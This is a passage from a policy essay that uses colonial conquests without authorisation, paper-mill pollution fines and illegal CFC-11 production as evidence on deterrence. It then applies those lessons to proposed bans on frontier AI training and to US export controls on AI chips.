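If this account is right, unauthorised conquests should make up a smaller share of expansion where ministers could communicate quickly and where keeping the territory was dangerous. To test this, Anderson collected 258 cases of expansion, excluding purchases, temporary occupations, unclaimed land and failed attempts. He counted a case as authorised if the head of government or the foreign, defence or colonial minister had ordered or approved it in advance. To count a case as unauthorised, he required evidence from one primary source or at least two secondary sources. He left seven cases unclassified. He suspects that the true share of unauthorised conquests is higher than 22%, because governments hid such episodes and historians often attribute a conquest to "Russia" or "Japan" without asking who ordered it. His codebook gives a short narrative and a justification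 for each case, so other historians can dispute them.

He measured communication by whether the territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power took it. The counts below follow from his figures.

| Territory when taken | Unauthorised | Authorised | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a telegraph station | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| Without one | 45 | 75 | 38% |

The gap between risky acquisitions and others is nearly as large. Anderson called an acquisition risky if, for example, the territory belonged to, bordered or was allied with another great power, or if it belonged to a strong regional state such as the Ottoman Empire. Unauthorised conquests made up 9% of the risky acquisitions and 32% of the others.

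Much else changed during the decades when telegraph lines spread, and the lines reached nearby places first. Anderson therefore ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome while holding the others constant. He controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, whether the expansion was part of a wider war, whether it was a conquest or an annexation, and the great power's administrative capacity, democracy and relative strength. A telegraph station was associated with a probability of unauthorised expansion about 23 percentage points lower, and risk with one about 14 points lower. The margins of error are wide, roughly 9 to 38 points for the telegraph and 3 to 25 for risk. The telegraph result held up in every alternative calculation he reports. The risk result was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa,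 where 24 of the 55 unauthorised conquests took place.

A bigger limitation is that the data contain only successful expansion. Anderson left out the failures because an officer whom ministers quietly overruled seldom appears in the histories. The percentages therefore do not measure how likely an officer was to disobey, or how likely ministers were to keep what he took. A telegraph station might have lowered the unauthorised share by making it easier for ministers to order conquests themselves, without preventing any unauthorised ones. The low share in risky places could mean that officers held back, or that they went ahead and ministers returned the land, in which case the episode dropped out of the data. Finding out which requires looking at particular cases, including some conquests that governments refused to accept.

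### Tashkent, which Russia kept

In the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts reaching south into the Kazakh steppe, more than 1,000 km apart, and Tsar Alexander II ordered the army to join them. In June 1864 Mikhail Cherniaev, who commanded the eastern force, captured the town he had been told to capture, and the army made him a major general. Anderson shows that Cherniaev's orders went no further. But in September he took Chimkent, a city of the khanate of Kokand that ministers had meant to acquire later. He had told the general staff that he would do it on his own responsibility. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, asked who could guarantee that Tashkent would not be next. The tsar called the conquest "a glorious affair" and gave Cherniaev a decoration.

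Cherniaev attacked Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia, within weeks. The assault failed and left 16 of his men dead and 62 wounded, and this time the tsar regretted the useless attack. In November the foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, assured the European powers that Russia would advance no further than Chimkent. In February 1865 Miliutin sent word that Cherniaev was to undertake nothing without specific orders.

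The nearest telegraph station was at Orenburg, a month's journey from the front. At the end of April Cherniaev marched on Tashkent again, citing a threat from the neighbouring khanate of Bukhara. He wrote to his superior on 2 May that he had been compelled to advance. The city surrendered to his force of fewer than 2,000 in June. Gorchakov and Miliutin still thought Tashkent should be independent, but when the ruler of Bukhara demanded that the Russians leave, both decided retreat was unthinkable. Britain, whose reaction had worried Gorchakov most, did very little. Russia formally annexed the city in August 1866.

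By then the tsar had recalled Cherniaev, after he kept disobeying orders and mismanaged the money for the occupation. But Alexander received him warmly, the War Ministry blamed Bukhara in its accounts, and the government later sent Cherniaev back as governor-general of the whole region. He had learned from Chimkent and the first attack on Tashkent that the tsar minded defeat much more than disobedience.

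The historian Morrison, in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?*, rejects the view that officers on the spot dragged Russia into Tashkent. He argues that the War Ministry and the governors of Orenburg had advocated taking the city since the late 1850s, and that the government at least tacitly authorised the assault of 1865. Anderson acknowledges the earlier calls but says that the tsar and his foreign minister opposed them, and the orders of February 1865 support him. Whichever is right, the written order did not stop Cherniaev, who had won a medal for taking Chimkent without orders and could reasonably discount it. Tacit permission is hard to distinguish from a well-founded expectation of forgiveness, and the figure of 22% depends on many such judgements.

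### Ili, which Russia gave back

Konstantin von Kaufman, who became governor-general of Russian Turkestan in 1867, had assured the tsar that he did not fear supervision. The next year he conquered Bukhara without authorisation and refused an order to return it. In 1870 he proposed to occupy the Ili valley, just across the Chinese border, where a Muslim rebellion had ended China's control. The government rejected the proposal. Anderson quotes a letter in which Kaufman admitted that the highest authority had forbidden him to take Chinese territory. Kaufman sent troops in anyway, and in July 1871 their commander declared the valley Russian "in perpetuity".

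Russian ministers told China that they would return Ili once China had restored order in Xinjiang, the surrounding region. They may not have expected to have to, but by 1878 a Chinese army had reconquered the rest of Xinjiang. Russia then demanded concessions, and in 1879 a Chinese envoy agreed to surrender the valley's strategic passes. His government rejected the treaty, sentenced him to death and prepared for war. Russia had about 5,000 soldiers in the area and believed that China had as many as 180,000. Russia had also just fought an expensive war with the Ottoman Empire. At the end of 1880 the tsar's advisers agreed to return the valley, apart from a small strip, for nine million roubles. China recovered the valley in February 1882, almost eleven years after Kaufman's troops had marched in.

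Anderson compares Ili with Tashkent because nearly the same ministers decided both, and he concludes that the danger of war explains the different outcomes. The comparison is useful but imperfect. In 1872, when China was in no position to threaten him, the tsar formally promised to return Ili, so he was never as committed to keeping it as he was to keeping Tashkent. The fear of war better explains why Russia finally honoured the promise and dropped most of its new demands. Kaufman remained governor-general until he died in 1882, even though his government had given up his conquest.

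### Manchuria, where ministers had warning

Both Russian officers operated beyond the reach of the telegraph, but Japan's Kwantung Army could exchange cables with Tokyo. This force of about 10,400 guarded a Japanese-run railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. From 1929 two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, planned to seize the whole region. They wanted its raw materials for a future war with the West, and Ishiwara expected the Soviet Union to occupy Manchuria if Japan did not.

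Anderson recounts that ministers in Tokyo had ample warning. On 4 September 1931 the Foreign Ministry received a telegram reporting a plot among young officers of the Kwantung Army. A week later the emperor questioned the war minister about discipline. On 15 September the Japanese consul general in Mukden, the region's main city, cabled that the army was assembling troops and munitions, and the War Ministry sent General Tatekawa to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters warned Itagaki by cable, and the plotters brought the attack forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due. They had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

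That night a lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway, and the army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. By the time the war minister sent the order at six that evening, the army had occupied Mukden and Changchun. Four days later the cabinet ordered the army to stay out of northern Manchuria, but it took the northern city of Tsitsihar in November and Harbin in February.

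The cabinet knew what was happening but had little power to stop it. Under the constitution the army answered to the emperor, and field officers had wide freedom to plan and conduct operations. The military had to approve the army and navy ministers, either of whom could bring down a cabinet by resigning. Newspapers and voters supported the invasion enthusiastically. Officers in a secret society plotted coups in March and October 1931, and the October plot included killing the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro. Rumours reached Tokyo that the Kwantung Army might secede from Japan. Dismissing Ishiwara would no doubt have been lawful, but ministers had reason to think they might be killed for it.

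Fear of the other powers restrained the cabinet at first. Wakatsuki worried about Soviet intervention and about sanctions, which could have ruined a country whose foreign trade equalled about 35% of its national output. Neither came, and in December the Soviet Union offered Japan a nonaggression pact. As the danger receded, the case for withdrawal weakened, and Wakatsuki's government fell that month. His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, favoured a harder policy in Manchuria, but in February 1932 he warned that events there might lead officers to believe that, if they united and caused a disturbance, their superiors "would finally give ex post facto approval to all matters". On 1 March Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria. In May young officers murdered Inukai. Ishiwara received a decoration and early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister.

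Nagin's idea that a sanction depends on a chain of stages fits this case well. The government learned of the plot before the offence took place, but the later stages failed almost completely, so more consuls and telegraph lines would have made no difference.

Italy's government had similar trouble in 1919, when the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio marched on the Adriatic port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia. He set out with 186 soldiers. Italian troops who had orders to stop him joined him, and he reached the city with at least 2,000. Italy owed its wartime allies billions of dollars, and the American president, Woodrow Wilson, refused to let it have Fiume, so the government would not accept the conquest. D'Annunzio still held the city for fifteen months, until the navy fired two shells at his palace. Nobody punished him.

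Anderson finds no unauthorised conquest by a great power after Manchuria. Better communications and firmer civilian control over armies probably helped prevent them, but the great powers also nearly stopped conquering territory. He counts 254 acquisitions up to 1945 and four since. Unauthorised attempts may have continued among smaller states. He cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without civilian orders.

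### From officers to firms

Most of the people in these cases disobeyed orders rather than statutes. A minister who gives an order can usually waive it, and nobody else has standing to complain. A regulator that ignores a breach of a statute may have to answer to a court or a legislature, and rivals or citizens can sometimes sue. A company that breaks a statute should therefore find it harder to get approval after the fact than Cherniaev did. How much harder depends on how much discretion the law gives the regulator and how easily the government can amend the rule.

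The government's interest also differs, because the state owned any province an officer took, whereas the profit from breaking an AI ban goes to the developer's shareholders and the government gains only indirectly, through taxes, jobs or useful services. That should make the government less tempted to approve the breach afterwards, though perhaps not if it thinks the company's work gives it an advantage over a foreign rival. Companies can also lobby, sue and move abroad, which may be enough to discourage a weak agency, but they cannot threaten ministers with a coup, as army officers could in Tokyo in 1931.

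The private agents were the closest to modern firms. Anderson describes how Carl Peters, who led a German colonial organisation, annexed land in East Africa without authority. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, kept it in 1885. Five years later Peters did much the same in Kenya and Uganda, but Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the territory up because he feared a conflict with Britain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's freedom to expand is a reason to expand too, and Ishiwara reasoned that way about the Soviet Union. But rivals that could retaliate also restrained these conquests most reliably, because they could punish an agent's expansion when its own government would not. Similarly, a developer whose government is inclined to forgive it may have more to fear from a foreign regulator that controls access to a large market.

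Sunk-cost reasoning carries over most directly to AI developers. Once a developer has spent the money to train a forbidden model or put up a forbidden building, an official who asks only whether it is now worth having will often say yes. That is a reason not to destroy the model or the building, but it doesn't justify letting the developer keep the profit. The tsar could have kept Tashkent and dismissed Cherniaev the same week. Similarly, a regulator that is unwilling to shut down a running service can still take away what the company earned by starting it illegally, if the regulator has the legal power and officials are willing to use it against a popular firm.

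## Two pollution rules and the firms under them

Hardly anyone in the imperial cases was punished for disobeying, so those cases can't show what happens when an authority imposes a penalty. Pollution control gives better evidence because agencies fine factories and someone measures what the factories release. Paper mills in the United States and foam makers in China stood to save money by polluting. Most obeyed, and when some didn't, outsiders could count the violations.

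### One fine, many mills

The Clean Water Act forbids American factories to discharge waste into rivers and lakes without a permit, and the permit limits how much they may release. The pulp and paper industry is the country's largest discharger of fine suspended solids and of organic waste that uses up the oxygen in water. A mill can save money by going over its limit, for instance by putting off maintenance or producing more than its treatment plant can handle.

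Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills answered to 23 authorities, mostly state environmental agencies. Each mill measured its own discharge and reported it monthly, and inspectors visited about once a year. Just under half of the mills broke a limit at least once, for a total of 423 violations. The authorities issued 24 fines in response, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. That is about $2,700 per violation, a trivial sum for a mill of this size.

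The two economists estimated the chance that a given pipe would exceed its limit in a given month. They asked how that chance changed if the authority had fined any mill in the state during the previous year, and whether it changed further if the authority had fined the pipe's own mill. They controlled for the state, year, season, mill size, recent inspections and other factors. They also accounted for the fact that regulators inspect and punish worse offenders more.

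One additional fine cut the rate of violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. The drop ranged from 31% to 75% depending on the state. In the second year the estimated effect fell to about 27%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A crude comparison of violation rates in years after a fine with those in other years, without a statistical model, gives a drop of 62%.

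Nearly all of this effect reached mills that had not been fined. The reduction shared by every mill in the state was 64%, and the fined mill's additional response raised the total only to 67%. Earlier researchers had looked only at how the fined plant behaved afterwards. Because each authority oversaw an average of nine mills, they would have missed most of a fine's effect.

Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. A mill knows what it saves by exceeding its limit, but it has to guess what the authority will do, since officials have wide discretion and let most violations go. When officials fine one mill, its neighbours learn that these officials do punish violations, and they raise their estimate of the risk. The fined mill learns much the same thing, which is why it improves only slightly more than the others. When violations go unpunished, mills lower their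 estimate. Because mills give more weight to recent events, a reputation for toughness fades unless the authority renews it.

In terms of the deterrence condition, a fine on one firm raised p for all of them, or at least their estimate of it. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%, so doubling the fine would reduce them by only about 7% more. Formal notices and orders without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect. Extra inspections reduced violations much less than extra fines did, and the effect of the inspections faded quickly.

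This evidence comes from the mills' own reports, which a manager frightened by a neighbour's fine could falsify instead of cleaning up. Shimshack and Ward compared what mills reported with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. Employees could also go to prison for false reporting. But inspectors had to talk to the management before a visit, so a mill could have behaved well only while they were there, and the comparison would not have caught that. Gray and Shimshack (2011) offer some reassurance in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, a review of the wider evidence, which found that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations.

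It is unlikely that much of the improvement came from bad spells that would have ended without a fine. On average more than five months passed between a violation and the fine, and bad spells typically lasted three months or less. It is harder to rule out that a new agency head fined one mill while making threatening telephone calls to the rest. The estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of the calls. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines during the period, so the estimate depends on what happened in a few states.

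Complying also cost these mills little. They already owned treatment plants, and fines mostly led them to run the equipment properly. On average they discharged only about 35% of what their permits allowed, and in a typical month slightly over 2% of them were in violation. Shimshack and Ward's study therefore shows how to get firms from good compliance to very good compliance, but it can't show that a $48,000 fine would have made a mill build a treatment plant it didn't have, let alone shut down.

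### Weaker results elsewhere

Reviews that cover other kinds of corporate offence are less encouraging. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for every quantitative study of whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce corporate crime, and found 265 that qualified. They sorted the results into 40 categories by type of intervention and research method, and had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19. Most of the averages pointed towards deterrence but were not statistically significant, and in some categories the intervention seemed to increase corporate crime.

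Punishment, which had the most data, showed the same tendency towards deterrence, with few significant effects. The existence of a law modestly deterred companies, but only in studies that compared different firms or places at a single point in time, which can't easily separate the law's effect from other differences between them. The older and less rigorous studies also found stronger effects, which weakens the case for deterrence further.

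Two years later the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis of 58 studies. They found that only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, significantly deterred offending by companies when used alone, and even this result depended on how researchers had designed the studies and measured the effect. They favour combining several measures, and compare this with strategies that police have used against gang violence.

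These averages should not count too heavily against the evidence from the paper mills. They pool price-fixing, fraud, unsafe workplaces and pollution. Four of the reviewers later conceded in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling is problematic when a field has no agreed definition of its subject. A non-significant average also doesn't prove that punishment fails. With price-fixing or fraud, researchers often see only the offences that the authorities have uncovered. An agency that doubles its effort may prevent some offences and uncover more of the rest, and the two effects can cancel out in the figures. By contrast, the mills' violations appeared in their monthly reports whether or not anyone acted on them.

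The evidence on deterrence is strongest where a regulator can measure a breach. This may be because deterrence works better there or because researchers can observe it more easily, and probably both are true. Some firms obey environmental laws for other reasons, so Shimshack (2014) goes a little too far in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* when he writes that these laws are "largely nonbinding guidance" without monitoring and enforcement. He and Alm accept in *Environmental enforcement and compliance* that deterrence can't explain all the behaviour they reviewed.

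The size of the firm matters too. Gray and Shadbegian, in *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), examined how 116 pulp and paper mills responded to air pollution rules between 1979 and 1990. Mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions. If AI developers are like the larger companies, inspections will have little effect on them unless regulators can follow up with stronger measures.

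### A treaty that made obedience cheap

American regulators could enforce the Clean Water Act within one country, but a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) needed the agreement of every country with a chemical industry. Manufacturers used these synthetic gases in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. CFC-11 was especially good for foam because it forms the bubbles as the plastic sets, then stays inside them as insulation. When it eventually escapes and reaches the upper atmosphere, its chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

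The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, at first required them only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. Within a few years they had tightened this to a complete phase-out, with small exemptions. Richer countries had to finish by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty binds governments, whose ministries then have to control the firms that run the factories, so it has the same chain of principals and agents as a colonial empire.

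The treaty used trade restrictions to deal with rivals outside it. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, then stopped selling to them, and restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. In the earlier two-firm table, a firm earned 2 more by expanding alone than under joint restraint, so it would do better to join the treaty if staying outside cost it more than 2 in lost exports. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. The trade measures probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because governments rarely had to use them against a large producer.

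Poorer countries also objected that they had released little of the gas and should not have to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China and India, which had stayed out, joined over the next two years. The fund has paid for new equipment in factories that used CFCs and compensated manufacturers that closed their CFC plants. A government that accepts such money must also show that the plants closed.

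None of this would have worked as well without substitutes. Chemical companies developed gases that did less damage, and many uses had simpler alternatives. Makers of spray cans switched to other propellants, and foam makers could use hydrocarbons such as pentane. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits before the treaty existed. It expected regulation in the United States anyway and preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors. Under the ban, firms could keep selling refrigerators and insulation and only had to replace the chemicals in them.

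### Too much gas in the air

By 2010 governments were reporting that production of CFC-11 had practically ended. Old foam and refrigerators still held a large stock of the gas, which scientists call the bank. This gas leaks out slowly, so emissions should have kept falling as the bank shrank.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that they had risen instead. Most of the team worked for the American government's atmospheric research agency, NOAA, which samples air at remote sites around the world. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year. By 2015 to 2017 it was falling by only 1.0 ± 0.2. (The ± figures in these studies are one standard deviation, so the true value should lie within the range about two times in three.)

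The slower fall in CFC-11 could have come from new emissions or from slower breakdown of the gas in the upper atmosphere, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern Hemisphere had widened by 50%. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air high in CFC-11 now also carried other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Those gases had risen and fallen together since at least 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

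Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that emissions had risen from 54 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 thousand in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes, or 25 ± 13%. More detailed simulations using recorded winds suggested that unusual air movements might account for up to half of the increase.

The team then asked whether the gas could have come from a lawful source. Demolishing old buildings would release some, but demolition should begin in the rich countries that installed most of the foam in the 1970s, and emissions in the United States were falling. The old bank would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate to account for the gas. Factories also make a little CFC-11 by accident when they produce other chemicals, but probably not enough. The remaining explanation was that somebody was making the gas and not reporting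 it.

NOAA's remote stations could trace the emissions to eastern Asia but not to a country. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Their instruments recorded a spike when the wind came from a polluting region. Computer models that reconstruct how the weather carries a plume could then trace many spikes back to the places that caused them.

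On this evidence, eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* names Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces as the main source. Rigby and colleagues put the region's share of the worldwide increase at 40% to 60% or more. Nobody has located the rest, which could have come from many places because the two stations pick up very little from western China or from most other countries.

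### Why the foam makers did it

Before the 2019 study appeared, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, and reporters from *The New York Times* visited factories in China. Foam makers told them openly that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. Each factory gained little by the standards of the AI industry, but many were small businesses for which a modest saving on materials mattered, and those that bought the legal chemical had to compete with others that didn't.

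The law itself may have increased the temptation to use the banned chemical. One of the main substitutes in foam was HCFC-141b, a related chemical that does less damage to ozone. The Protocol was phasing this out too, and developing countries had to freeze their use of such chemicals in 2013, around the time the illegal emissions began to rise. A tighter supply of HCFC-141b would have made the banned chemical more attractive. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

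A foam workshop also had little reason to expect to be caught. Inspectors who checked official records would have found that production of the gas had stopped years before, and buyers can't see which gas is in a refrigerator's walls. The instruments that could detect the gas measured the combined emissions of a whole region. For any single factory, p stayed close to zero until the scientists' findings gave the Chinese government a reason to investigate.

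### The crackdown and the fall

China carried out special inspections in late 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal plants and announced stricter enforcement. Measurements from NOAA and a second, independent network show that emissions dropped quickly.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69 ± 10 | About 15 |
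| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

The wide error margins on the world figures come largely from uncertainty about how long the gas survives in the atmosphere. Changing that lifetime estimate moves all three figures up or down together, so scientists know the changes better than the levels. World emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes, or 26 ± 9%, between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes below their 2014–2017 level, which accounts for about 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the worldwide fall from those years. The fall came before the pandemic closed factories in 2020.

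The inspectors found far too little illegal production to account for the emissions. Either they closed more plants than the published figures show, or most of the offenders stopped without being caught. If the offenders stopped on their own, the foam trade behaved much as the paper mills had: the authorities punished a few firms, the others revised their view of the risk, and the effect was larger on the firms nobody inspected than on those that were fined.

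The dates make this less certain. Factories that make CFC-11 also release carbon tetrachloride, a raw material, and CFC-12, a by-product. Emissions of both from eastern China started to fall one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. NOAA's findings became public only in May 2018. Something else may therefore have started the decline, and the crackdown may have finished it.

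The government did not approve the breach. Approval would have been awkward because China had taken money from the Multilateral Fund to close these plants, and foreign scientists could detect whether the gas was still being emitted. The government also had little to lose by refusing. The profits had gone to obscure workshops and a few illegal chemical plants, which gave China no advantage over a rival power and had no influential allies in government. The tsar kept Tashkent because it seemed worth keeping, and no minister could have made that case for a cheap foam factory in Shandong.

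Despite this episode, the ban did not fail, since nearly all the world's manufacturers had given up a useful and profitable chemical for good. The increase in emissions that caused alarm was less than 4% of the late-1980s peak of about 350 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Illegal production was larger than that increase because most of the gas stayed in the foam. Estimates of this production for 2013 to 2018 range from 25 to 100 thousand tonnes a year. The upper estimate would exceed what all developing countries together reported making at their peak in the late 1990s.

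### Would this work on AI training?

A ban on training certain AI models would resemble these rules in form, but would lack several of the things that made them work.

Both pollution rules covered something instruments can measure. CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts for decades, so illegal emissions show up in air samples that any government can take without permission. A training run leaves no such trace, and methods of detecting one from outside are still immature. The mills are a more useful model for AI. A developer could report its training compute every month, as a mill reports its waste, with auditors to check the figures and prison for employees who falsify them. Training compute is a poorer measure of danger than organic waste is of harm to a river, but a law can still set a numerical limit on it.

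There are so few frontier developers that a government could afford to keep inspectors permanently inside each of them. But with so few, it would also be harder to maintain a reputation for punishing violations. The authorities in Shimshack and Ward's study imposed 24 fines on 217 mills in nine years. At the same rate, an authority with five developers would impose one fine about every 16 years, but the study found that a fine's deterrent effect had largely worn off after two. To keep the threat credible, the authority would have to punish a much larger share of violations than the mills' regulators did, or find another way to convince developers that it would punish them.

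A mill could also learn from its neighbour's fine because the two were so alike. But if a government fined a small AI company, a developer that supplies models to the armed forces could reasonably think that it would be treated differently. A penalty against the most favoured developer would persuade the others, but officials would be most reluctant to impose that one.

The largest difference is the cost of obeying. Paper mills and foam makers could obey and keep making their products, but a developer that may not train a more capable model has no cheap substitute that does the same job. Some narrower bans are more like the ban on CFC-11, because a company told not to use one kind of data or offer one feature can usually sell a slightly different product. But a developer that broke a ban on frontier training would gain many times what the foam makers saved, and even that small saving was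 enough for them to break the law once they thought nobody was looking.

Compensation on the model of the Multilateral Fund would also be expensive. The fund has spent a few billion dollars over more than three decades, less than Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A pause might cost the company only part of that revenue, but no government has offered compensation on such a scale. Trade measures look more promising, because an AI developer outside a treaty would still need advanced chips, which few countries can make.

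Slow detection would be a problem even for a well-designed ban. More than five years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the paper that revealed it, and the crackdown came too late to recover what the factories had already made. By the beginning of 2020, between 90 and 725 thousand tonnes of additional gas had gone into walls and refrigerators, from which it will leak for decades. This will probably not delay the ozone layer's recovery much. A forbidden AI model would also still exist after its production stopped, and in five years its developer could have copied it, sold access to it and used it to build several successors.

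## American export controls on AI chips

Governments can't yet detect a foreign company's training runs from outside, but they may be able to keep it from getting AI chips. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022, which makes its export controls the longest-running legal ban aimed at the growth of AI capability. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they bind suppliers rather than the developers themselves. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that selling the forbidden chips is legal inside China. The companies that must refuse sales are Nvidia, the Californian firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, and the manufacturers, server assemblers, resellers and cloud companies between Nvidia and the user.

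### What suppliers may not sell

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Suppliers need a licence from BIS to send China any chip above certain technical limits, and for years its default was to refuse. Similar rules cover the machines that make chips. BIS says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

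Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would have missed them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that American jurisdiction also covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American content, and some that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so a manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea can't simply take over the sales that Nvidia gives up. In the earlier two-firm table's terms, the ban binds most of Nvidia's rivals as well as Nvidia. The main exceptions are China's own chipmakers, led by Huawei, and the equipment controls are meant to limit their output.

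Until November 2026 the rules had two large gaps. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says suppliers needed a licence to sell to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not among the 40, so a company there could buy the best chips without a licence and might pass them on illegally. It could also keep the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet, which was generally legal.

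### Chips made to fit the limits

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, and later the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the limits on calculation, part of a package that closed loopholes in the 2022 rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

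Nvidia then designed the H20, which has roughly 15% of the H100's computing power but plenty of memory, making it much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. That is around $82,000 per H100 equivalent, while smuggled H100s in the same study cost about $25,000 each before the smugglers' mark-up. The H20's memory accounts for part of the difference, but Chinese companies would hardly have paid so much for a weakened chip if they could have bought the full one. The limits therefore changed what Nvidia sold and what its customers got, even though Nvidia kept its Chinese customers.

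Officials had more trouble deciding what to do about the H20 itself. BIS began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The government lifted the restriction in July, and in August the White House announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell such chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). China then restricted H20 imports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the Chinese would no longer accept degraded chips.

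On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 and with more memory. The Wire China (2026) points out that on the same day the Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling ring, in which a Houston man had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The government was punishing a man for selling a chip to China while allowing Nvidia to sell it there. This was legally consistent, because he had no licence, but it can't have done much to persuade other smugglers that the chip was dangerous.

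In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their customers, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate that the cap would have allowed about 900,000 chips to be shipped to China.

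BIS approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China's government withheld permission for large-scale imports because it wanted companies to use domestic chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several of the largest internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter ending in October, then told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. China's import policy had come to limit H200 sales more than the American licence requirement did, and repealing that requirement would have changed very little.

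### The rule of November 2026

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended licensing requirements to most of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

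Eighteen months later it brought back part of the idea. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to leak from those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if suppliers file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip exports to the United Arab Emirates now also need licences, except for some preapproved buyers.

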